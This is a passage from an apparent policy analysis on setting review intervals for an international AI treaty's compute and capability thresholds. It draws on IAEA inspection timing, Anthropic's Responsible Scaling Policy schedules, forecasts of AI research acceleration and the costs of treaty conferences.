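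Aarne and Petrie also give a reason to worry less about drift. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so those developers should stay ahead and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. On this view, governing the moving frontier is enough. This argument may justify a large k for a reporting threshold, but it is much less convincing for a cap that binds everybody, because then nobody is allowed to train the stronger defensive model.

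Doubling k lengthens the interval by only one doubling time, so a disagreement over k is easier to settle than it looks. At the current rate, the intervals proposed by a delegation that wants k = 4 and one that wants k = 8 differ by 3.6 months.

### Whether drift measures risk

The parties care about danger, though, and a doubling of the time horizon need not double the danger. Lewis, who doubts that any capability measure has equal steps, gives the example of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would transform the world and a higher success rate would add comparatively little.

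This is right, and it rules out reading k = 4 as "four times the risk". But it affects the choice of k more than the formula. Suppose risk rises as some power a of the tracked quantity, and the parties will accept an r-fold rise in risk. Then:

k = r^(1/a)

If the parties accept a fourfold rise in risk and risk grows as the square of the time horizon, k is 2, and with D at 3.6 months the limit on T + L is 3.6 months. If risk grows as the square root of the time horizon, k is 16 and the limit is 14.4 months, four times as long. Nobody has measured the exponent a, so the parties would have to guess it or, more likely, argue about k directly.

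The formula works less well when risk rises in a sudden step. Suppose models become able to break into a power grid's control system somewhere between a 30-hour and a 40-hour horizon. At the current rate, the horizon grows from 30 hours to 40 in about six weeks, a drift of only 1.3. A constant k of 4 would be far too loose near such a step and needlessly strict far below it. Parties who suspect a step should reduce k as models approach it.

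### The timing of nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long faced a similar problem. It checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons, and it must decide how often to inspect. To do so, it starts from what its safeguards glossary calls conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb.

| Material | Conversion time |
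|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxides and other compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested the process and made the bomb's other components. They also leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

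The agency wants to detect a diversion before the state can finish converting the material. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should therefore roughly match conversion time, although a longer time may be acceptable in a state that the agency has found to have no undeclared material. The agency set timeliness goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. One month is at least three times the conversion time for metal, the form that can be converted fastest, so the goal follows conversion time only loosely there.

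The agency also has something like a drift tolerance. It plans its checks around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

The agency's safeguards system has become less uniform over time. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) describe its shift in focus from individual facilities to the state as a whole. Between 1988 and 1995, the agency wrote Safeguards Criteria that fixed how often inspectors should check each type of facility. In the criteria, the agency assumed that any state might be able to convert diverted material, whatever else it knew about that state.

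Since the early 2000s, the agency has drawn up separate plans for individual states, based on an analysis of how each could acquire weapons material. If it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce checks at some of that state's facilities. It reached that conclusion for 75 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency still bases inspections mainly on the old criteria in states that have no plan of their own.

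The precedent shows that governments will accept a schedule based on a technical estimate. But plutonium metallurgy changes slowly, so the agency can use the same conversion times for decades. AI changes much faster, so an AI treaty would have to re-estimate D at every review.

### How Anthropic schedules its tests

The closest precedent within AI is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which committed the company to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design the tests so that they would give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval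 between tests, training could continue while staff ran them.

This is the condition T + L ≤ D × log₂ k, measured in compute instead of calendar time. A sixfold buffer allows 2.6 doublings. The fourfold step uses two of them and leaves 0.6 for the lag. If effective compute doubles every 2.1 months, as the industry's recent growth rates imply, that means a test every 4.2 months, with about five weeks to complete it. Effective compute can quadruple much faster than that within a single training run, which is a good reason to measure the interval in compute instead of months.

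The plan was hard to carry out. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In the same entry of the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), it acknowledged that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that existing methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. This is a problem for basing k on evidence, because a company with full access to its own models could not confirm a factor of six, and a treaty body would know less.

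By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. The company measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for them. It hoped to finish each assessment within about a month. If a model was only just below a danger threshold, the responsible official could limit further training to less than another fourfold step. The 2023 version had also suggested that more dangerous models might need tests at every doubling. Both the training limit and the more frequent tests reduce k near a point where risk may jump.

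*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a critic of the policy's six-month deadline, who complained that the policy promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed and wanted a commitment to a full assessment at least that often. A reply from the company's side insisted that the policy already said so. Treaty drafters can avoid this dispute by writing "at least every six months" and naming the event that starts each six-month period.

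Anthropic has since stopped tying its schedule to compute. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a February 2026 rewrite of the policy, under which the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Version 3.4, in force from July, also requires each report to describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. T is therefore at most six months and L at most one. With D = 3.6, time horizons grow 3.8-fold in those seven months, just within k = 4. Effective compute, which doubles every 2.1 months, grows about tenfold, well beyond the old sixfold buffer.

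Extra analyses partly fill that gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic judges what counts as significant. Rival states would be unlikely to trust each other with that judgement, so a treaty would need a numerical threshold or an independent body to decide.

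The 2026 policy also treats a doubling of the rate of AI progress as a warning sign. In the company's example, effective compute that had been growing ninefold a year would grow 81-fold a year, which would halve D from 3.8 months to 1.9. For a treaty with k = 10 and a three-month lag, the longest review interval would fall from 9.6 months to 3.3. It would fall by about two thirds rather than half because the lag stays the same.

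## Allowing for growth rates that change

In the formula T = D × log₂ k − L, D is the doubling time over the coming months, but the parties can measure it only for past months. Recent forecasts of AI progress show how much past and future doubling times can differ.

### How recent forecasts have fared

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted how long METR's record time horizon would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours, and horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. At that rate, the record would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra predicted a median of 24 hours because growth seemed to have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February. In *I underestimated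 AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the record would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The March figure may turn out less accurate than the January range it corrected. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the record will be about 35 hours at the end of December, inside the January range and about a third of the March figure. The comparison is rough because the November tests used harder tasks. Still, a treaty office that had reset D in March from the two latest models would have set it to two months, which would probably have been wrong.

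The AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, erred in the other direction. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

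Less than three months later, METR published findings about Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that these findings imply a factor of 1.7. All the forecasters then moved their expected date for an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff into 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

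Whether a forecast was too fast or too slow can also depend on the measure. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But according to Naam, at an 80% success rate, the scenario's time horizons are 111 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for real work inside the company.

### Evidence for faster growth

METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team looked at test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. The main public result uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5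 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

The estimate is fragile, since other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR also warned that Anthropic's models may be overfitted to the tests, and that the company's comparatively slow earlier growth makes its recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

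If the pace of capability growth has doubled, a compute cap could go out of date more than twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only algorithms sped up, they must have sped up by more than a factor of two. The growth rates given earlier can illustrate this, assuming they describe the period before the acceleration. Effective compute then grew by 5.64 doublings a year, 2.32 from training compute and 3.32 from algorithms. To double that total to 11.28 while compute still supplies 2.32, algorithms must supply 8.96, or 2.7 times as many as before. (Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3.) The doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, which determines how fast a cap goes out of date, would fall from 3.6 months to 1.3.

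Cotra then estimates how much extra research labour this would take. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries 2.7 times as fast therefore takes about seven times the labour. The requirement keeps rising because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra puts it at roughly tenfold today. AI must therefore keep getting better at research just to hold the new pace, and the acceleration could either compound or fade.

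Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines which of these is more likely by breaking the process into the steps of a loop. Better models do more research work, which adds to total research effort, which in turn produces better models. METR's findings persuaded Davidson that the link from better models to more research work is much stronger than it had seemed. They are less informative about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will limit the loop. Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps on its own. It doesn't test the milder view that computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible. In an earlier version of the post, Davidson expected progress to become two to three times as fast once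 AI does all AI research, even without a runaway loop. That would shorten a doubling time of 3.6 months to between 1.2 and 1.8 months.

### Evidence for slower growth

Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year, because larger investments take longer to carry out. Epoch AI estimates these delays:

| Way of getting more compute | Investment | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
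| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in 17 months. A company that has to wait four years for a chip factory can keep up that pace only by committing the money long before it knows whether its next few models will be profitable.

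In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They note that training compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute. The growth rate of time horizons must then be proportional to that of compute. If compute growth fell from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year, which is half as many doublings, a time-horizon doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 7.2 months.

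That model assumes that AI can't speed up research without faster growth in compute, but METR thinks this is happening at Anthropic. The constant rate for time horizons is also out of date, since METR's newer estimates show that growth sped up after 2023. The model is still a useful guide to what happens if AI's help with research turns out to be small.

Gains from reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, could also become more expensive. A developer who spends 1% of a training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold by adding 9% to the total budget. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, a tenfold increase makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Some forecasters therefore expected growth to return to a seven-month doubling time during 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of 3.6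 months does not yet show this slowdown.

For the next year, the evidence for faster growth seems stronger, because METR's finding concerns the present, while delays in building factories take years to have their full effect. But this comparison applies when companies can train whatever they like.

### How a treaty changes its own growth rate

A treaty that restricts training also changes the growth rate its drafters used to set the review interval. If a cap stops training compute from growing while algorithms keep improving tenfold a year, the doubling time of effective compute rises from 2.1 months to 3.6 months. If the treaty also restricts research and halves the pace of algorithmic progress, the doubling time rises to 7.2 months. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that all progress depends on compute growth, halting compute growth would also stop time horizons from growing.

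But companies that cannot train larger models would have a strong reason to move staff and chips to improving smaller ones. With AI researchers helping them, algorithmic efficiency might double every 1.3 months, as in the calculation based on Cotra's argument. Before a treaty enters into force, credible estimates of capability growth under the cap therefore range from doubling in a little over a month to no growth.

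The parties have to re-estimate D once the treaty is in force. The older data don't reflect the treaty's effects, so the technical body would have to start a new data series.

Suppose the treaty body can measure the efficiency of lawful models to within half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4, at each of two dates. If the two errors are independent, the measured change has an error of about 0.7 doublings. If the true doubling time D is 3.6 months, efficiency doubles 1.67 times in six months, so the estimate of D could fall anywhere from 2.5 to 6.2 months. With measurements a year apart, the range narrows to between 3.0 and 4.6 months. The first interval should therefore be short, and the parties should not lengthen it after only one half-year of slow growth.

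### Averaging over several growth rates

A treaty office that is unsure of D can assign probabilities to several values. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it gives a 25% chance to the old doubling time of 7 months, 50% to the current 3.6 months, and 25% to 2 months, which is roughly what D would be if today's pace doubled.

| D | Probability | Drift after 12 months | Contribution to the mean |
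|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 25% | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 3.6 months | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 months | 25% | 64 | 16 |

The median drift is 10, but the mean is about 22. Drift grows exponentially, so errors in the expected growth rate don't cancel out. Slower growth than expected lowers drift by about 7, while faster growth raises it by 54.

Whether the parties should plan for the median or the mean drift depends on how harm rises with drift. If harm is proportional to drift, expected harm depends on the mean. Parties who accept a tenfold drift and know that D is 3.6 months can use data up to 12 months old. With the three possible values of D, mean drift reaches tenfold after 9.3 months. Subtracting a three-month lag leaves a review interval of 6.3 months instead of 9, although the central estimate of D is the same in both cases.

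Uncertainty about the growth rate shortens the review interval more when harm rises more steeply with drift. The limit of 12 months falls to 8.4 months if harm grows with the square of drift, but only to 11.1 months if each doubling does the same amount of harm. The parties could reasonably ignore the uncertainty for a reporting threshold that mostly creates extra paperwork as it goes out of date. For a cap meant to prevent a catastrophe, they should shorten the interval when they are less sure of the growth rate.

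If the parties waited a year for better data before committing to frequent reviews, as delegates may suggest, they would learn which growth rate was right only after most of the damage was done. In the 2-month case, drift rises from 8 after six months to 64 after 12.

### Planning for the fastest credible rate

The simplest remedy is to use the shortest defensible doubling time. With k = 10, a three-month lag and D = 2, the review interval is 3.6 months. This keeps the treaty within its drift tolerance in all three cases, but it means reviewing the treaty more than twice as often as the central estimate requires.

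This remedy fails if growth is faster than anyone thought credible. An office that had used the 95th percentile of the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August model would have planned for a speed-up below 1.7, which looked too low by November. There is also no obvious limit to the speed-up an office should plan for. A delegation that wants constant reviews can point to Cotra's warning that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. With k = 4 and D = 2, the interval would be one month, which is shorter than the lag.

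### Setting each review date from the latest measurement

The parties could instead recalculate the interval at every review. The treaty would fix k, L and the method for measuring D, and the technical body would put the latest D into the formula. Upper and lower bounds keep the result practical. With k = 10, a three-month lag and bounds of three and 12 months, the rule works like this:

| Latest measured D | Interval from the formula | Next review after |
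|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 months | 2 months | 3 months |

A self-adjusting interval saves meetings when growth is slow, but it always reacts late. Suppose the office measures a D of 3.6 months and schedules the next review nine months later, and growth then immediately speeds up to a doubling every two months. By the time a new threshold binds, the data behind the old threshold are 12 months old and drift is 64. An upper bound of six months on the interval would have limited drift to 23. The upper bound therefore protects the parties more than the formula does, and they should base it on the fastest credible growth rate.

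Saturated tests are a less obvious problem. When models can solve nearly every task in a test, a much better model scores only slightly higher. Growth seems to slow, D seems to rise, and the rule schedules the next review later just as the office becomes less able to measure what models can do. METR's tests were close to this point in February. They included 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The treaty should treat a saturated test as missing data and apply the shortest interval until the technical body has a better test.

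Time horizons could also rise misleadingly fast. Cotra observes that people can usually split a month-long project into smaller pieces, so a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any length. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability, and the parties would reconvene needlessly under the rule. Cotra doubts that projects divide so neatly, but a second measure would guard against this error.

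Any rule that sets review dates from measurements also gives people a reason to influence the measurements. A company that wants fewer reviews can keep its best model away from the testers. Mowshowitz points out that results from Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump, with the growth rate otherwise unchanged, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's internal models. Governments that want more reviews could argue for tests on which models are improving quickly.

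People who measure growth honestly can also disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, while Cotra read METR's evidence as showing that it already had. Rival governments would have more to gain from such a dispute than a company and its reviewer.

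The treaty can reduce these problems by requiring testers to include unreleased models and keep their tasks secret. It can also let one fast measurement shorten the interval at once, but require two slow ones in a row to lengthen it.

### Indexing the threshold

An indexing rule moves the threshold itself. If the parties expect algorithmic efficiency to double every F months, the cap after t months is:

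cap = starting cap × 2^(−t/F)

With F = 3.6, a cap of 10^24 FLOP falls to about 10^23 after a year. If the forecast is exactly right, the most capable lawful model stays the same and drift remains at 1. Otherwise, only the difference between the actual and the forecast growth accumulates:

drift = 2^(t/D − t/F)

The next table compares a fixed cap with one indexed at F = 3.6 after 12 months.

| Actual D | Drift with a fixed cap | Drift with an indexed cap |
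|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 3.6 months | 10 | 1 |
| 2 months | 64 | 6.3 |

With the same probabilities as before, indexing cuts the mean drift from 22 to 2.2. It also gives the parties more time when they have underestimated growth. At D = 2, a fixed cap drifts tenfold in 6.6 months and the indexed cap in 15. Small errors have little effect. If the actual D is 3 months, the indexed cap drifts by a factor of only 1.6 in a year.

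A drift of 0.33 means that the cap has become three times as strict as the parties intended. Companies would lose lawful business because of a forecasting error, and their governments might threaten to leave the treaty. A fixed cap never becomes too strict in this way as long as algorithms improve, so indexing removes some of the risk that the treaty will be too lax but adds a risk that it will be unpopular.

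A falling cap also gets harder to enforce. If it falls tenfold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP drops to 10^22 in two years, and Scher and colleagues' draft exempts training runs below that level from monitoring. The formula would still give the right cap, but inspectors would have to find clusters of only about sixteen chips. The parties would need to lower the monitoring threshold too, or accept that the cap no longer works by itself.

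How easily a company can game an indexing rule depends on what the formula uses. A growth rate written into the treaty is hard to manipulate between reviews, because no new measurement affects it. Heim and Koessler mention a rule that keeps the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run to date. That rule is much easier to exploit, because one company could raise the threshold for everybody by training a single enormous model. It would also soon stop working if the treaty capped the size of training runs, because the largest lawful run would stay the same size while algorithms kept improving.

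Indexing a cap works best with a firm upper limit on the review interval. Suppose the parties index the cap to an efficiency doubling time of 3.6 months, review that rate every six months and take three months to put a new rate into force. If efficiency doubles every two months, drift reaches a factor of 4 before the correction, compared with 23 under a fixed cap. If it doubles every seven months, the cap becomes 2.3 times too strict before the parties can relax it.

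## Weighing the cost of frequent sessions

The formula T = D × log₂ k − L gives the longest review interval that keeps drift within tolerance. If the parties met more often, their thresholds would be more accurate, but they would spend more money and staff time and reopen old disagreements more often. The best interval balances these drawbacks against the harm from outdated thresholds.

### What a session costs

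Governments share the cost of their treaty meetings based on estimates from the United Nations. Its *Estimated costs of the Preparatory Committee and Seventh Review Conference* (2010) put the Biological Weapons Convention's 14-day review conference of 2011 at $1.1 million. Its *Estimated cost of the 2010 Review Conference* (2008) gave two figures for the NPT's conference, $4.0 million and $7.6 million, which rose to $8.7 million and $13.4 million with three preparatory sessions included.

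Documents account for most of the gap between the two NPT estimates. Delegations submitted an unusually large number of documents to a preparatory session in 2007, and the conference works in six languages. At that volume, the conference's documents would cost $4.2 million, compared with $1.4 million at earlier levels. Meeting services came to $446,400 in both estimates.

A short session costs much less than a long one. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, holds meetings of several lengths. The figures below come from the United Nations' *Estimated Costs Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2025), its *Estimated Costs 2026 Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2025), and similar United Nations notes (2023, 2025).

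| Meeting under the conventional weapons treaty | Length | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly conference on one protocol | 1 day | $88,400 |
| Yearly meeting of the parties | 3 days | $195,100 |
| Review conference | 5 days | $299,100 |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | 10 days | $325,400 |
| The same group, with more time | 20 days | $560,000 |

Among the first three meetings, each extra day adds about $53,000 to the cost. An extra day of technical talks in the expert group adds about $23,000, less than half as much.

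The treaty also pays $620,900 a year for support staff. In *Potential outcomes of the Ninth BWC Review Conference*, Littlewood (2021) reports a similar pattern for the Biological Weapons Convention, whose 12 meeting days a year cost about $1.5 million, including some $905,000 for its support unit. A treaty needs such staff whether its parties meet once or four times a year, so most of their pay is not a cost of meeting more often.

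These are small sums for governments. At the 2025 prices in the book's draft treaty, $1.1 million would buy about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Small countries pay almost nothing. The United Nations' *Financial report* (2024) lists Tuvalu's unpaid share of one NPT preparatory session as $14.

Diplomats' time is scarcer. The NPT's five-year cycle takes about 50 working days, 20 for the conference and 10 for each of three preparatory sessions. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention gave a working group on strengthening the treaty 15 days a year, citing limits on money and staff, according to the *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). CBW Events (2026), a service that reports on these talks, describes how the parties had to shorten a later session when they added one in February 2026. An AI treaty with a 14-day conference every six months would take 28 days a year, nearly twice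 the working group's allowance. A large country can send a different team to each meeting, but a small one may have to miss some.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 ran into the same problem. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warn that meeting every six months can strain organisers and keep poorer countries away, and that summits become repetitive if governments have no time to carry out earlier promises. The gaps between summits have grown, from roughly six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine between Seoul and Paris and twelve between Paris and New Delhi.

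### Conferences that end without agreement

A session can also fail in public, as the NPT's eleventh review conference did on 22 May 2026, when it ended after four weeks of talks without a final document, according to UN News' *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* (2026). The document needs unanimous approval, and the parties last agreed on one in 2010, since the 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one. Adnkronos' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that negotiators repeatedly revised the draft and deleted disputed passages, but a phrase urging Iran not to seek nuclear weapons stayed unresolved until the end.

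The parties could not agree to meet sooner, either. The Netherlands proposed holding the next conference in 2030, with two preparatory sessions instead of three, but the conference's president found no consensus for this. The parties settled on 2031 and three sessions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *(16th meeting) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). A year earlier, a preparatory session had failed to adopt its chair's plan for strengthening the review process, the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported.

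The Biological Weapons Convention has done somewhat better. Its 2001 and 2016 conferences broke down over future work, but Littlewood notes that the parties resolved both disputes within a year. More recently, a dispute has kept them from adopting rules of procedure for their yearly meetings. Without those rules they cannot hold a substantive meeting, and CBW Events (2025) reports that they have not properly discussed even the budget since the last review conference.

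The NPT's obligations stay in force when a conference fails, but an AI treaty whose threshold can change only at a conference would be stuck with an outdated threshold. Only one of the NPT's last four conferences produced a final document. If an AI treaty's six-monthly sessions succeeded at the same rate, its threshold would change once every two years on average. With D at 3.6 months, the tracked quantity grows about 100-fold in that time.

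### The square-root rule

Suppose each session costs the parties K, counting money, staff time and political trouble, and each doubling of drift costs them c per month. With an interval of T months, sessions cost K/T a month. If capability doubles every D months, drift climbs steadily between reviews from zero to T/D doublings. The average is half of that, so drift costs cT/(2D) a month.

monthly cost = K/T + cT/(2D)

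A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The slope of the total, −K/T² + c/(2D), is zero when:

T = √(2KD/c)

Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to restock a warehouse. Only the ratio K/c matters, which helps because nobody has measured either number for a treaty. A delegation can estimate the ratio by asking how many months it would tolerate a threshold that is one doubling out of date to avoid one more session. If the answer is five, K/c is 5. The best interval is then √36, or 6 months, when D is 3.6 months, and √70, or about 8.4 months, when D is 7 months.

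The review interval shrinks more slowly than the doubling time, D, because the parties are balancing drift against the burden of holding sessions. If D halved and they halved the interval too, drift would stay the same but they would hold twice as many sessions. The total burden is lowest if they accept somewhat more of both, so halving D shortens the interval by only 29%. As D falls from 7 months to 3.6, the drift at the end of each interval rises from 2.3 to 3.2.

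Rough guesses are good enough. If the true value of K is 20 instead of 5, the best interval is 12 months instead of 6. Meeting every 3 months or every 12 months when 6 would be best raises the total cost by only 25%. Larger errors raise it much more. At D = 3.6, the total cost of a three-year interval is three times that of a six-month one, and the total cost of a five-year interval is five times as high.

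The procedural lag does not affect this result. It makes every threshold L months older, which adds cL/D to the monthly cost however often the parties meet.

Failed sessions shorten the best interval, because the parties need more chances to agree. If each session succeeds with probability q, the average age of the threshold rises from T/2 to T(2 − q)/(2q). When half of all sessions fail, the average age triples and the best interval falls from 6 months to 3.5. But this assumes that each session's outcome is independent of the last. Delegations that could not agree about Iran in May would probably not have agreed in August either, and a second failure might make the treaty look worse than a long gap between sessions would.

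### If harm grows with drift

The square-root rule assumes that every doubling does the same harm. If harm is proportional to the growth itself, the fourth doubling does eight times as much as the first. Suppose an outdated threshold costs c × (drift − 1) a month, which is still c at one doubling. The monthly cost becomes:

K/T + c × [D(2^(T/D) − 1)/(T ln 2) − 1]

The lowest point has no simple formula, but it is easy to find numerically. The table uses K = 5, c = 1 and no lag, and also shows the maximum interval for a drift tolerance of 4.

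| D | Best interval if each doubling does equal harm | Best interval if harm grows with drift | Maximum interval for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.4 months | 7.7 months | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 5.1 months | 7.2 months |
| 2 months | 4.5 months | 3.5 months | 4 months |

The best intervals differ by less than a month at D = 3.6, but meeting too rarely now costs far more. A 12-month interval costs twice as much as the best one, and a three-year interval costs 87 times as much, while meeting every three months adds only 20%. Parties who don't know how harm grows should therefore choose an interval that is somewhat too short. The lag now matters too, because drift has already built up by the time a new threshold binds. A three-month lag shortens the best interval from 5.1 months to 4.1.

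At D = 2, the square-root rule gives a longer interval than the drift tolerance allows. The parties should use the shorter of the two. The maximum interval allowed by the drift tolerance shrinks in proportion to D, so once growth is fast enough, this maximum determines how often they meet, whatever the sessions cost.

### Research on how long agreements should last

Political scientists have studied a related choice, between signing an agreement for good and signing it for a fixed term with a chance to renegotiate. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models two states that do not know how an agreement will divide its gains. In the simplest version, they can commit for two periods, or sign for one and renegotiate after seeing how it went. Both dislike risk, so each would give up some expected gain to avoid being stuck with a bad deal, but renegotiating also reduces their gains,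 and so does breaking a commitment.

Greater uncertainty about the gains makes renegotiation more attractive, because the states have more to correct. Noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes it less attractive, because the states learn less from experience. As an illustration from standard Bayesian statistics, if uncertainty about the gains has variance u and the noise has variance n, one period of experience reduces u by u²/(u + n). When u and n are both 4, the reduction is 2. If n rises to 12, the reduction is only 1, and a renegotiation that was barely worthwhile no longer is.

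*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) tested related predictions on a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States used fixed terms more when uncertainty was high and when they were more averse to risk, and less when fixed terms were costly. In Koremenos's later book, *The Continent of International Law*, fixed terms appear in just over half of the environmental agreements sampled and over 80% of the economic ones. *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?* (Haftel and Thompson 2018) similarly found that states tended to renegotiate investment treaties after learning from arbitration cases what the treaties committed them to.

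Koremenos (2019) argues that under some common conditions a fixed term is what makes a commitment credible, since a state is less likely to break a promise it can soon revise. This is a reply to delegates who object that frequent reviews make a treaty look temporary. Frequent reviews could also make each bargain easier. Koremenos (2009), in a working paper also called *The Continent of International Law*, summarises an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that states bargain harder over terms they expect to last a long time. A government that dislikes a compute cap may accept it for six months when it would refuse it for five years. If so, K falls as the interval shortens, and the square-root rule overestimates the best interval.

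Koremenos's model fits an AI treaty's political terms better than its thresholds. In the model, the parties face a single uncertainty about who gains from the agreement, and they gradually resolve it. They can then make the agreement permanent, as the NPT's parties did in 1995 after an initial 25 years. But parties that know the right compute cap for this year still don't know the right one for next year, because algorithms keep improving.

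Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, come closer to that situation. They model a borrower and a lender who deal with each other indefinitely, and show that costly information can explain why the two sign contracts that last several periods but not forever. They could update the terms every period if information were free, but because it is costly, it makes sense to wait until their old information is poor enough to be worth replacing. By the same reasoning, cheaper capability tests justify more frequent reviews of an AI treaty. The model has only two parties, though, so it leaves out the difficulty of getting 190 others to consent to a change.

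Noise also makes an AI treaty's political questions harder to answer than its technical ones. A year without an AI disaster might mean that the treaty works, or it might be luck, and another six months would do little to show which. A technical body can measure how much compute a given capability takes far more directly, which is a reason to review thresholds more often than the treaty as a whole.

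### When a review has nothing to decide

Even a free session is useless if nobody can tell whether anything has changed. If measured growth has an error of e doublings, the shortest useful interval is:

T = D × e

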